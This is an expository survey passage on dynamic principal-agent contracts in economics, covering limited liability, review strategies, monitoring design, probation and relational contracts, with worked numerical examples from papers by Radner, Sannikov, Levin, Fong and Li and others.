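Peter DeMarzo and Michael Fishman had already derived a contract with debt, equity and a credit line in a discrete-time model published in 2007. When cash flow arrives in lumps, a bad report can push the agent's stake below the lowest workable level, as in the running example, and the investors use a lottery to decide whether to continue. In continuous time, W reaches R without jumping past it, so no lottery is needed.

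*Dynamic Security Design* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2004) explains why the relationship has to be long. If the manager's cash flow averages 10 a year with a standard deviation of 5, and each month brings either a gain or a loss with equal probability, the loss is 0.61 and the gain 2.28. Investors who lend for a single month advance 0.61 to cover a possible loss. In a good month 2.89 comes in, but the manager can keep all of it and claim that the month was bad. The investors never recover their 0.61, so they don't lend, although the firm earns 0.83 a month on average. A longer contract lets them threaten to withdraw their funding.

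In Biais and colleagues' version, the firm holds a cash reserve instead of drawing on credit. It pays dividends when the reserve is large enough and shrinks or closes when the cash runs out. Interest payments on its debt fall as its performance improves. Biais and colleagues prove that, as the periods get shorter, this contract converges to the one DeMarzo and Sannikov derived directly in continuous time. The proof matters because such convergence can fail when one side has hidden information. In the limit, the firm's share price becomes more volatile after bad results.

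### Rare accidents and smaller firms

A manager who may cause an explosion or a banking crisis poses a harder problem. The losses exceed his wealth, so others bear them. Such accidents are also rare, so the punishment for each one has to be large.

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, by Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, studies a manager who can privately neglect safety. Suppose the probability of an accident is 5 percent a year if he takes care and 15 percent if he doesn't, and neglect saves him effort worth 1 a year. To make him take care, each accident must reduce his promised utility by at least 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. This is the same calculation that gave 3.33 in the running example.

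Suppose that the manager of a firm of fixed size discounts at 10 percent a year and that his stake has reached 25, the level at which the principal starts to pay him. She pays him 3.00 a year, of which 2.50 is interest on his stake and 0.50 compensates him for the risk of an accident. An accident cuts his stake to 15 and stops his pay, although he keeps working. If there are no further accidents, the interest and compensation add to his stake instead, and it returns to 25 after about four years.

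If a second accident follows immediately, his stake falls to 5, and he can't lose another 10. The principal therefore halves the firm, so that neglect saves him only 0.5 a year and losing 5 is enough to deter it. If the firm's size doesn't change again, he needs about seven years without an accident before she pays him again. In general, an accident shrinks the firm only if the manager's stake before it was less than twice what an accident costs him. The principal shrinks the firm as little as possible, since a smaller firm earns less.

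With continuous fluctuations, a small stake is enough to motivate the manager for the next instant, so the firm can keep its full size until his stake reaches zero. An accident takes a large part of the stake at once, so the principal has to shrink the firm before the stake runs out. She never needs to close the firm completely, because after each accident she can reduce it to a size at which his remaining stake still motivates him.

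The firm can also grow, but growth makes neglect more tempting. When expansion is expensive enough, the principal expands the firm only once the manager's stake is large relative to the firm's size. She does so before she starts to pay him, because growth makes postponing his pay less costly. If she could see whether he was careful, she would instead give him all his pay at the start, because he is impatient.

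In the long run, the firm's size depends on whether growth outpaces the cuts. Biais and colleagues prove that if the firm can grow only very slowly, its size goes to zero with probability one. If expansion is cheap enough to always be worthwhile and the maximum growth rate is high enough, its size grows without limit. With the numbers above, a maximum of 1.9 percent a year is high enough. They also prove that two identical firms cannot have opposite fates, with one vanishing in the long run and the other growing forever.

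The manager's promised utility grows or shrinks with the firm, so he need not end in misery, unlike the households in Thomas and Worrall's model. Those households are cheaper for a lender to motivate when they are poor, whereas under limited liability a poor agent is the most expensive to motivate because he has little to lose.

These results depend on profits, accident damage and the temptation to neglect safety all rising in proportion to the firm's size. The model can also describe a regulator who limits a company's activity after accidents. The regulator then has reason to restrict a company that may have done nothing wrong, just as an employer must dismiss an honest worker after a failure.

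### When the contract has an end date

A fixed end date changes the value of protecting the agent's stake, because he has less and less time to lose it. *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon* (Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve, 2026) adds limited liability to Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which the agent otherwise gets a constant share of output. The agent is paid once, at the end, and the payment can't be negative.

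Without the floor on pay, the agent's share is 1/(1 + aσ²), where a measures his risk aversion and σ the noise in output. With the floor, the principal multiplies this share by the probability that the agent's stake stays above zero until the end. If aσ² is 1, the share is 0.50 without the floor, and 0.30 with it for an agent who has a 60 percent chance of keeping his stake. As the end date approaches, this probability rises towards one for any agent with a positive stake, so his share rises towards 0.50.

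The probability that the agent will still have a stake matters because extending the contract by a day creates a surplus only if he has one on that day. If he is likely to lose it before then, the principal does better to protect it by giving him weaker incentives now. An agent with a larger stake therefore gets stronger incentives, but the difference disappears near the end of the contract.

An agent whose stake reaches zero knows that his final payment will be zero, so he does nothing for the rest of the contract. This can happen however large his initial stake is, and it is almost certain if he starts with very little. The principal therefore gives a new agent a positive initial stake, even if the agent would accept less. Bovo and colleagues call this stake a "golden hello", and it must be larger for longer contracts.

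Economists usually explain stronger incentives near retirement with career concerns. Young managers work hard to build a reputation, so firms have to replace this motive with pay as they get older. Bovo and colleagues get the same pattern without reputation. An empirical test would have to separate the two explanations, for example by comparing managers with the same time left before retirement but different stakes.

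### Probation as a milder punishment

Dismissal takes away the agent's whole future with the principal. The principal could instead put him on probation, with lower pay until his results improve. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, calculates how large the loss of pay must be. The paper deals with networks whose members are paid to supply hardware, for example for data storage or wireless coverage. Software audits the members and automatically penalizes those who fail, by taking fines from their deposits and moving them to probation.

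A member complies if the fine plus the discounted loss from probation is at least the gain from cheating divided by the resulting increase in the chance of failing an audit. In the running example this ratio is 3.33. Suppose there is no deposit, one failure leads to probation, and one success restores good standing. Pay depends on a member's standing at the start of each period, so a failure today lowers his pay next period. Normal pay must therefore exceed probation pay by at least 3.33/0.9 = 3.70.

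Longer probation can weaken incentives. Suppose a member on probation needs two successes in a row to return to good standing and earns the same low pay until then. If pay is 3.70 higher in good standing than on probation, a member in good standing loses 6.70 by failing, which is more than enough to make him work. But a member who has just entered probation loses only 3.00 by failing again, because a success would only move him to another period at the same low pay. He shirks unless the difference in pay rises to 4.57.

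With two stages of probation, this weakest punishment is

(r₂ − r₁) + 0.81 × (r₃ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are pay in the two stages and r₃ is normal pay. The factor of 0.81 is the discount factor times the chance that a working member succeeds. A raise after the first success therefore counts for more than the same raise later. Qazi proves that a single stage gives the same deterrence at no greater cost than any longer ladder, unless some other rule limits what the network can pay.

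Probation avoids losing honest members who fail through bad luck, but it is expensive. If pay during probation has to cover the cost of effort, as Qazi assumes, members get 1.00 a period on probation and 4.70 otherwise, an average of 4.33. A flat wage with dismissal costs 1.70 a period, and the one-off bonus costs 3.00. Dismissal is cheaper because it puts all of the agent's future pay at risk, rather than one period's extra pay as in one-stage probation. If a member forfeits 2 from a deposit after each failure, the difference between normal and probation pay can fall to 1.48, but members must have the money for the deposit and leave it locked up.

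Members can also escape probation by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Without a deposit, rejoining has to cost them at least 3.33, the discounted value of returning to good standing at once. The network could charge an entry fee, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

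## How close to full efficiency can a patient relationship come?

In the running example, an honest agent fails one period in ten. A principal who reacts to every failure therefore keeps punishing agents for bad luck, whether she dismisses them, shrinks their jobs or puts them on probation. She would make fewer mistakes if she waited, because she can judge effort much better from a hundred results than from one. But waiting only works if the agent cares about a punishment that may be far in the future.

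### A review every hundred periods

The benchmark is the surplus the two parties could earn together if the principal could observe the agent's effort. With the earlier payoffs of 4 after a success and −6 after a failure, this surplus is 2 a period. Under limited liability, a one-off contract may capture none of it, because the expected bonus of 3.00 uses up the principal's entire gain from asking for effort.

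Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, showed that patient parties can come close to the full surplus by using what he called a review strategy. The principal pays a constant wage for a fixed number of periods, as if she were certain of the agent's effort, and then counts his successes. If he has met a quota, a new review phase begins. Otherwise, the parties first spend a penalty phase behaving as they would in a one-off deal.

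Suppose the wage is 2, so that each side gains 1 a period while the agent works, and the principal reviews the agent every 100 periods. An honest agent expects 90 successes, with a standard deviation of 3, while an agent who always shirks expects 60. If the principal sets the quota at 81, the honest agent fails about one review in 500, and the agent who always shirks passes fewer than one in 100,000.

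Suppose the penalty is 200 periods without work or pay. If the parties hardly discount the future, an agent who always shirks gets 2 per period for 100 periods and nothing for the next 200, an average of 0.67 per period. An honest agent averages 0.996.

The agent may also be tempted to shirk only some of the time. A margin of 9 successes offsets about 30 periods of shirking, since each one lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3. The agent can therefore shirk in up to 30 percent of periods and still expect to reach the quota. Radner's solution is to lengthen the review and let the margin grow more slowly than the review but faster than the standard deviation. With 10,000 periods, for example, the margin might be 285. This is 9.5 standard deviations, so an honest agent almost never fails, but the margin offsets at most about 950 periods of shirking, or 9.5 percent.

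Longer reviews require more patience. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that starts after 100 periods counts for less than 0.003 percent of its size today. At 0.999 it counts for 90 percent. With a review of 10,000 periods, the discount factor must be about 0.99999 for the penalty to count for that much.

Radner's theorem covers any efficient arrangement that both sides prefer to the one-off deal. For any shortfall, however small, some review strategy brings both sides' average payoffs per period within that distance of the efficient ones, provided their discount factors are close enough to one, but still below it. Neither side has to commit to anything. If the principal stops paying the agreed wage during a review, for instance because the agent has already met his quota, the agent stops making an effort for the rest of the review and for a further penalty phase.

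The theorem also holds for a risk-averse principal, for results other than success and failure, and for an agent who privately learns something about each period's conditions before he acts. It relies on those conditions being independent across periods. The argument would fail if the agent observed an event at the start that mattered throughout the relationship.

### Why reviews are not the best contract

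Review strategies can be nearly efficient for very patient parties without being optimal, and Radner pointed out where they lose effort. An honest agent usually has his 81 successes after about 90 periods, and nothing he does in the remaining ten affects the review. An agent with only 50 successes after 70 periods can't reach 81 even if he succeeds in all 30 remaining periods, so he gives up.

Radner suggested paying the agent a share of the proceeds from successes beyond the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. Radner did not know whether these changes would be enough to make the strategy optimal. *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990) considers a rule without a deadline, in which the principal pays a constant wage and keeps the agent as long as his cumulative losses, measured against a required rate of profit, stay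 below a maximum.

The best contract under full commitment reacts to every result through the promised utility W. Sannikov calculated how much such a contract loses when the discount rate r is small. Write F̄(W) for the average profit per period that the principal could earn if she saw the agent's effort, and a for the effort she would then ask for. Her actual profit is approximately

F(W) ≈ F̄(W) − ½ r σ² h′(a)² |F̄″(W)|,

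so the loss is proportional to the discount rate. It also grows with the noise in output, σ, and with the curvature of F̄, which reflects the agent's risk aversion.

The efficiency loss shrinks with r for the same reason that it is cheaper to spread a bonus over many periods. If r is a tenth as large, the agent enjoys each change in pay for ten times as long, so the change can be a tenth of the size and its variance a hundredth. The fluctuations matter over a horizon ten times longer, so a tenth of the original loss remains.

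In Sannikov's worked example, an agent promised a continuation payoff of 0.34 would earn the principal a profit of 0.065 a period if she could see his effort. When she can't see it and the discount rate r is 0.1, she only breaks even, so she loses the full 0.065. The formula predicts a loss of 0.032, about half of that, so r = 0.1 is still too high for the approximation to be accurate. At r = 0.01 the predicted loss is 0.0032, or 5 percent of the profit she could earn if she saw his effort.

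As the loss disappears, most of the contract's dynamics disappear too. Over the 1/r periods that matter most to the agent, the standard deviation of W is about 0.26 at r = 0.1 and 0.026 at r = 0.001, so pay and effort hardly change over that time when r is small. W has no tendency to rise or fall, so the principal neither delays pay nor brings it forward, and she chooses effort as if incentives cost her nothing. Sannikov concludes that one can learn little about how careers develop from the patient case.

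The loss need not shrink this fast in other relationships. Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, studied games in which players see only noisy public signals of one another's actions. They proved that the gap between what players can achieve and the limit for perfect patience generally shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − δ, or with the square root if every player gets strictly more than he could guarantee himself. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the loss in Sannikov's model falls by a factor of about 100, while these gaps fall by factors of about 3 and 10.

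### When nobody gains from a punishment

In some relationships the loss doesn't vanish as the parties become more patient. Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin gave an example of a partnership that stays a fixed distance from efficiency for every discount factor below one. In a principal-agent relationship, the principal usually gains at least part of what the agent loses when she cuts his pay. Partners who see only their joint result don't know whom to blame, so they can only punish each other together, for example by not cooperating for a while, and neither gains what the other loses.

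Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce worked out the cost of such punishments in a 1991 paper on partnerships, and the calculation also applies to a principal whose punishments don't benefit her. Suppose a failure has probability p if the agent works and ℓ × p if he shirks, so ℓ is the likelihood ratio. Effort costs him c, and a failure triggers a punishment that destroys value P. He works if

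(ℓp − p) × P ≥ c.

The smallest sufficient punishment is therefore P = c/((ℓ − 1)p). An honest agent suffers it with probability p, so the expected loss per period is

p × P = c/(ℓ − 1).

In the running example c is 1 and ℓ is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the loss is 1/(4 − 1) = 1/3. The wage of 1.70 that goes with dismissal included the same 0.33, to compensate an honest worker for the risk of losing his job. The same formula gives the 0.50 a year that the manager in the accident model received for bearing risk, since neglect made accidents three times as likely and 1/(3 − 1) = 0.50.

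Neither the chance of a failure nor the discount factor appears in the formula. If failures were ten times rarer with and without effort, the principal would need a punishment ten times as large but would use it a tenth as often. If the parties react to each result separately, patience allows larger punishments but leaves the expected loss at 1/3 of a unit per period, so they keep at most 1.67 of the surplus of 2. To do better, they need stronger evidence before they punish.

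### One punishment for many periods

One way to get closer to full efficiency is to report results less often. Suppose nobody learns the results of two periods until both are over, and the agent is then punished only if both were failures. An honest agent is punished with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and shirking once raises this to 0.04. If we ignore discounting within the two periods, the punishment must be at least 1/0.03 = 33.3 to deter shirking. The expected loss is 0.01 × 33.3 = 0.33, as before, but it now occurs only once every two periods.

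The agent also does worse by shirking in both periods. This saves him 2 but raises the risk to 0.16, which increases his expected punishment by 5. Each additional shirk multiplies the risk by four, so a punishment that deters one shirk deters any number of them.

| Periods between reports | Chance that an honest agent fails every time | Punishment needed | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
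| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 33.3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 333 | 0.11 |

Patience matters again here because it determines how large the punishment can be. The harshest punishment is to end the relationship, which is worth at most 2/(1 − δ). At a discount factor of 0.9 this is 20, too little to support reports every two periods. At 0.99 it is 200, enough for two periods but not for three, and at 0.999 it is 2,000, enough for three but not for four. As δ approaches one, the parties can make reports as rare as they like, and the loss per period goes to zero.

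The delay works only if the agent doesn't know how he is doing. If he learned that the first period had been a success, he could shirk in the second without any risk. Reviews like Radner's have this weakness, because the agent sees his results and knows when he can coast. (A principal with commitment power can also achieve more if she alone sees the results, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-recursive dynamic incentives*, point out, but that raises the separate problem of whether she reports them truthfully.)

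### Acting more often

A discount factor close to one can mean that the parties are patient or that the periods are short. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that the two aren't interchangeable, though economists often treated them as if they were. Making the agent more patient doesn't change the amount of information per period, but having the parties act every day instead of every month cuts it to a thirtieth.

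If the parties judge each period separately and their punishments destroy value, the loss per month is still c/(ℓ − 1), where c is the monthly cost of effort and ℓ is the likelihood ratio of the most incriminating result possible in a single period. Shorter periods therefore increase the loss only if they reduce ℓ.

Suppose the bad news consists of accidents, which happen at a rate of 0.1 a month if the agent takes care and 0.4 if he doesn't. The chance of an accident on any given day is about 0.0033 or 0.0133. The ratio is still 4, so the loss stays at 0.33 a month even when the agent acts frequently.

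Now suppose that the news is good. Large sales arrive at a rate of 2 a month if the agent works and 0.5 if he shirks, so the strongest evidence of shirking is a period without a sale. A month without one is 4.48 times as likely if he shirks, which gives a loss of 0.29 a month. Half a month without one is only 2.12 times as likely, and the loss rises to 0.90. For three days the ratio is 1.16 and the loss is 6.2, more than the whole surplus of 2, so the parties can no longer sustain effort. Three days often pass without a sale even when the agent works, so punishing him for them would hit agents who work almost as often as those who shirk.

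Output that fluctuates continuously, as in Sannikov's model, causes the same problem. Suppose effort raises average monthly output by one standard deviation and costs 1 a month, and the largest available punishment is 20. If the parties check output once a month and punish only very low results, they lose 0.09 a month. If they check more often and judge each result on its own, they lose 0.68 a month with checks every three days and 2.6 with checks every seven hours, because over a few hours the noise in output is much larger than the effect of effort.

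The order in which parties become patient and periods become short can therefore change how close the relationship can come to full efficiency. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let patience and period length vary at once. They derived a bound on the strength of players' incentives that depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary when everyone cooperates.

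### News of failure, news of success and noise

Sannikov's contract provides incentives mostly through transfers, so it works in continuous time even though the principal learns about effort only from noisy output. Once the agent's continuation value W is above the probationary range, a fall in W raises the principal's profit F(W), so a bad result mainly moves value from the agent to her. The only loss comes from the curvature of F, and it is small when each change in W is small.

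*The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) proved a general version of this for two players. When the players act very often, continuous, noisy signals are useful only for moving future payoffs from one player to the other. Sudden events can also trigger punishments that destroy value. Punishing only after two such events in the same period gives practically no incentive, because two events almost never happen in so short a time.

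Their example is a partnership in which each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if neither does. If only one works, he gets −1 and the other gets 4, so a partner gains 2 by stopping while the other continues. The three versions of the business have the same average payoffs and differ only in how news arrives.

- In the first version, the partners serve many small customers and revenue fluctuates continuously. They can't both be motivated, because that would require punishing them together on the basis of noise.
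- In the second, revenue comes from a few large accounts, so the sudden news is good. To motivate both partners, they would have to promise each other a better future after every sale. But when both are working they already have the best future available, so there is nothing to promise.
- In the third, revenue is steady apart from sudden losses, which arrive at a rate of 0.25 if both work and 3.25 if one stops. If each partner's future becomes worse by 2/3 after every loss, stopping costs 3 × 2/3 = 2 and both keep working.

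In the third version of the partnership, providing incentives reduces each partner's payoff by 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.17, which is what the formula gives for a temptation of 2 and a likelihood ratio of 13. The partners therefore earn 3.67 together instead of 4. In the other two versions, they can earn at most 3 together, for instance by taking turns at working. The order of the limits matters in the first version. For any fixed period length, sufficiently patient partners can get as close as they like to 2 each by punishing only extremely bad results, but for any fixed degree of patience, they can't do so once the periods are short enough.

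In all three versions, the partners can reward or punish each other only through their later behavior in the partnership. A principal who can pay bonuses can also use good news, because she can reward the agent out of her own share.

### What should a principal look for?

An employer can often choose whether to inspect rarely but thoroughly or collect frequent impressions, and whether to look for misconduct or outstanding work. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), a principal with full commitment can choose any kind of evidence about effort, at a cost that rises with its precision. The wage is fixed, so she can motivate the agent only by deciding whether he keeps his job.

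If the principal wants effort in every period, her best design is to look for rare but telling evidence of shirking and dismiss the agent the first time she finds it. As long as she finds none, the evidence she looks for becomes more precise and rarer. It becomes rarer so quickly that some agents are never dismissed, whereas in models with a fixed monitoring technology all agents are eventually dismissed.

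The condition for effort is

λ × (L − 1) × W = r × k,

where λ is the rate at which the incriminating evidence turns up against an honest agent, L its likelihood ratio, W his promised utility as an average per period and k the cost of effort. The honest agent's expected loss from dismissal, λ × W, is then rk/(L − 1), which is the earlier formula with a likelihood ratio that the principal chooses herself.

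With r = 0.1, k = 1 and a promise of 0.5, evidence with a ratio of 2 must turn up against an honest agent at a rate of 0.2 a period. If his promise has grown to 0.8 and the ratio is 5, a rate of 0.031 is enough. These ratios illustrate the condition and are not the optimal ones. Under the cost function in Wong's main example, monitoring costs 0.061 a period in the first case and 0.075 in the second. The principal is willing to spend more on monitoring an agent with a long record, because the agent has more to lose and dismissing him by mistake destroys more value.

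This design uses no warnings or partial evaluations, because they would show the agent where he stands and let him choose when to shirk, as he does when he coasts towards the end of a review. The principal does better to combine several weak signals into one that is strong enough to act on immediately. The agent's treatment therefore depends only on how long he has been employed. Frequent action does no harm either, because the principal can choose to learn nothing at most moments. Wong cites a 1981 finding by Jacob Mincer and Boyan Jovanovic that length of employment accounts for half of the variation in job terminations, and that the risk of termination falls the longer someone is employed.

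If the principal may also let the agent stop working, she can reward him with tenure. The best design then starts with a trial period of fixed length and takes one of four forms. In the first, she looks for bad news during the trial and grants tenure if she finds none. In the second, she looks for good news and dismisses him if she finds none. In the other two, an agent who gets through the trial without news stays under constant monitoring for both good and bad news.

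*Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (2023) studies a principal who divides a limited monitoring capacity between looking for evidence that confirms effort and evidence that contradicts it. She looks only for confirmation when the agent's continuation payoff is low, and mainly for contradiction once it passes a threshold. Suppose shirking gains the agent 1 a period and her checks catch him at a rate of at most 0.3 a period. Dismissal can't deter him if his continuation payoff is below 1/0.3 = 3.33, so she has to reward proof of effort instead. Wong's principal doesn't face this limit, because she can collect weaker evidence of shirking as often as she needs.

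Advice on what to look for changes when the principal wants to learn what kind of agent she has. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who has to hire or dismiss someone on probation. A good agent always makes an effort, while a bad one can imitate him at a cost. If the tests are too strong, the bad agent imitates the good one and they reveal nothing. He refrains from doing so only if

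(pass rate) × (H − V) + (failure rate) × (V − F) ≤ cost of imitation,

where the pass rate applies to an agent who makes an effort and the failure rate to one who doesn't. H and F are the bad agent's payoffs from being hired and dismissed, and V is his current continuation payoff.

Let H be 10, F be 0 and the cost of imitation 1 a period. When V is 2, the employer can use a test that catches the bad agent at a rate of up to 0.5, or one that recognizes a good agent at a rate of up to 0.125. When V is 8, the limits are 0.125 and 0.5. She therefore looks for failures when the bad agent expects little and for passes when he expects a lot. An employer with limited capacity should do the reverse, because she uses the threat to make the agent work, whereas here the threat must not be strong enough to make the bad agent imitate a good one.

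In equilibrium, probation leads to correct decisions but takes time. Tests that only good agents can pass shorten probation for good agents and lengthen it for bad ones, while tests that only bad agents can fail do the opposite. An employer who could commit at the start would keep the same test throughout probation, even after becoming nearly certain about the agent. Without commitment she can't do this, because once she is nearly certain she would rather hire or dismiss him at once.

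## Will the promised rewards and punishments be carried out?

Every contract so far relies on someone later doing something they may no longer want to do. A principal who owes a bonus of 3.33 would rather keep the money. A principal who has threatened to dismiss an agent after a failure may prefer to keep him, since she knows that he worked. Under full commitment, she must pay the bonus or dismiss the agent anyway. Without commitment, a contract can fail because one party breaks a promise, or because both parties agree to replace it with one they like better.

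### Promises that no court enforces

A court can enforce a bonus only if it can check the result that the bonus depends on. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, studied jobs where it can't. The firm and the worker both see how well the worker performs, but a court can verify only what the firm paid and whether the worker had the job. The firm can therefore refuse to pay a bonus the worker has earned, and the worker can take the wage and do nothing. Economists call their agreement a relational contract if they keep it because the future relationship is worth more to them than cheating.

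Suppose a broken promise ends the relationship. The worker makes an effort if the bonus plus his discounted gain from keeping the job covers the cost of effort. The firm pays the bonus if its own discounted gain from keeping him is at least as large as the bonus. Adding these conditions gives

δ × (worker's future gain + firm's future gain) ≥ cost of effort,

where a party's gain is the value of the relationship minus what that party could get elsewhere. The bonus drops out, because the firm loses what the worker receives. MacLeod and Malcomson proved that the parties can sustain the effort whenever this inequality always holds and both want to start. Only the total surplus matters, and the parties can divide it as they like.

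How the firm and the worker divide the surplus determines what kind of contract they need. If the firm keeps the whole surplus, the worker doesn't mind losing his job, so the firm has to pay him a bonus to motivate him. If the worker gets the whole surplus, the firm would lose nothing by withholding a bonus, so only the threat of dismissal can motivate him. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed a contract of this second type.

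Bonds and severance pay don't make more effort possible. Suppose the worker posts a bond of 5, which the firm keeps if the job ends. He now has 5 more to lose from a separation, but the firm has 5 more to gain, so their combined loss is unchanged. This assumes that the court can't tell a dismissal from a resignation. A firm can make a job so unpleasant that the worker quits, and a worker can behave so badly that the firm dismisses him.

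If the future surplus is too small to sustain the best performance, the parties may have to settle for less. Suppose performance p costs the worker p² and produces 2p, and the fixed cost of the job and the parties' alternatives together come to 0.8 a period. They can sustain the best performance, 1, if δ is at least 0.83. At δ = 0.8 they can sustain only a performance of 0.8, and if they are any less patient they can't cooperate at all.

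The parties need a surplus to lose, so at least one of them must be better off in the relationship than outside it. In a labour market, this means that either unemployed workers are worse off than employed ones or firms with vacancies are worse off than firms without. MacLeod and Malcomson show that unemployment and vacancies can exist at once, because workers and firms that don't trust each other don't form matches. If matched parties can renegotiate, either every worker has a job or every vacancy is filled, but the surplus can still go to either side, depending on what people expect. The unemployment in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model is one of several possible outcomes.

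### How large can a bonus be?

When results depend partly on luck, the reward must be larger than the cost of effort. Jonathan Levin analysed this case in a 2003 paper, assuming that both sides are risk-neutral and see the result. (When only the principal sees it, she can also lie about it, which is a separate problem.)

When both parties are risk-neutral and can pay each other, a payment today and a promise for tomorrow are interchangeable. In the version of the running example where the principal could fine the agent, the agent can pay 0.90 today after a failure instead of having his promise for tomorrow cut by 1. The principal can therefore settle with the agent in money after every result and start the next period on the same terms. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, points out that this works because money moves value between the parties without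 changing the total.

Levin concluded that if the parties can reach a certain joint surplus with a complicated contract, they can also reach it with a stationary one, which has the same wage, effort and bonuses in every period. They don't need to dismiss an honest agent, because he can pay for his failures in money.

The limit on this contract comes from the parties' willingness to pay. Let b₊ be the payment to the agent after a success and b₋ the payment after a failure, which is negative if he has to pay the principal. She pays b₊ only if it is at most her discounted future gain, and he pays −b₋ only if it is at most his. If S is their joint surplus per period, the discounted value of their future together is δS/(1 − δ), so

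b₊ − b₋ ≤ δS/(1 − δ).

The spread of bonuses can't exceed the discounted value of the relationship. Suppose a success earns the principal 3 and a failure loses her 7, so that output averages 2 when the agent works, and the joint surplus after his effort cost is 1. Effort requires a spread of 10/3, or 3.33, so

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10/3, which gives 3δ ≥ 10 − 10δ, or δ ≥ 10/13 ≈ 0.77.

At exactly this discount factor, the whole value of the relationship is at stake in every period. If the principal keeps the surplus, she pays 3.33 after a success and nothing after a failure, and the agent pays her a fixed 2.00 each period for the job. If the agent keeps it, he gets a fixed wage of 2.33 and pays her 3.33 after a failure.

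With a surplus of 2, as in earlier sections, a discount factor of 0.625 is enough. If both sides could see effort directly and the surplus were 1, the spread would only have to be 1, and the required discount factor would be 0.5. Noisy results therefore make a relational contract harder to sustain even when both sides are risk-neutral.

A court can sometimes enforce part of the reward, but a strong formal contract can weaken an informal one. In Watson's example, a worker chooses one of three projects or does nothing. His manager sees which project he chooses, but a court sees only a good or bad signal.

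| Project | Cost to the worker | Revenue | Chance of a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 0.25 |
| C | 22 | 28 | 1.00 |

Project A creates a surplus of 8, compared with 6 for each of the others, but no court-enforced bonus for a good signal makes the worker choose it. He prefers B to A at any bonus below 40, and C to A at any bonus above 22. To get him to choose A, the manager therefore has to add a reward that no court enforces.

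With a court-enforced bonus of 28, the worker is only 3 better off with another project than with project A. But if he and the manager fall out, he still chooses B or C, and together they earn 6 a period instead of 8. With a bonus of 4, he is 9 better off with B than with A, but he is also indifferent between B and doing nothing, so a breakdown can cost them the whole 8 a period. This larger loss more than offsets his stronger temptation to choose B, so the parties can sustain A with a discount factor of 0.53 if the formal bonus is 4, but they need 0.60 if it is 28.

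### When the agent cannot pay

Levin's contract requires an agent who can pay for his failures or for the job. Under limited liability, the principal has to motivate him by postponing his pay, but if she can't commit, she may later refuse to pay him. In the earlier example with a surplus of 2, the agent worked without pay until he had eight successes in a row and was then safe from dismissal. By then the principal expected no further profit, so she would lose nothing by keeping the bonuses she had promised him.

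The principal can keep this promise only if she still profits from the agent after he has earned his security. A bonus of 3.33 per success gives him a rent of 2 a period and leaves her with S − 2, where S is the joint surplus per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, she pays the bonus only if her discounted future profit, 0.9 × (S − 2)/0.1, is at least 3.33, so S must be at least 2.37.

Fong and Li (2009), in *Relational Contracts, Limited Liability, and Employment Dynamics*, found the same division in a general version of this model. If the surplus is high and the wage floor leaves the agent a large enough rent, the agent starts on probation at the floor wage. Probation ends in dismissal or tenure, and a tenured agent gets a bonus for every success. The principal uses job security as the reward for as long as she can, because keeping the agent preserves future surplus while a bonus only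 divides it.

If the surplus is low, the principal can never grant tenure. She rewards the agent with job security at first and adds bonuses once he has enough of it, but every failure still puts his job at risk. If she could commit, she would offer probation and tenure in this case too. So commitment changes the contract only when the surplus is low, and it then gives the agent a more secure job and higher pay.

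Fong and Li compare the probation phase with Henry Ford's five-dollar day, under which workers earned about $2.50 a day for six months before they qualified for $5. Some workers feared that Ford would dismiss them just before the six months were up. Fong and Li quote Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, who speculated that this fear kept Ford from making the probation longer.

### When the worker wants a steady wage

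Risk aversion also breaks the equivalence between payments and promises, because a risk-averse worker cares about when he gets his money. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall studied this case in 1988. Their model has no hidden effort. A risk-neutral firm insures a worker against changes in the market wage, and either side can leave at any time and trade at the market wage from then on.

Suppose the market wage is 4 or 16 with equal probability each period, and the worker's utility is the square root of his wage. The firm would like to pay him the same wage w every period. When the market wage is 16, he stays only if √w is at least 4 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. When the market wage is 4, the firm keeps him only if w is at most 4 + 6δ. With δ = 0.95, any wage between 9.30 and 9.70 satisfies both conditions. If δ is below 0.917, no constant wage satisfies both.

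In Thomas and Worrall's solution, the wage changes only when one side would otherwise leave, and then by as little as possible. With δ = 0.9, the wage ends up moving between 8.27 when the market is low and 10.78 when it is high. The worker gets less insurance than under full commitment, but much more than the market offers.

If the worker may leave but the firm may not, his wage never falls. At δ = 0.9, a firm that hires him in a low market on the cheapest terms he would accept pays him 4 until the market first turns high, and then 9.61 forever. The firm would like to cut his pay when the market falls again, but it has promised not to. These figures assume that he has no savings.

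Contracts of this kind keep the worker from ever wanting to leave. Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment*, argue that this is usually too expensive when the principal can hire a replacement. In their model, the worker's effort is also hidden, and he leaves when his promised utility falls below what the market offers minus the cost of moving. If the market offers him 5 and moving costs him 1, he leaves once his promised utility falls below 4.

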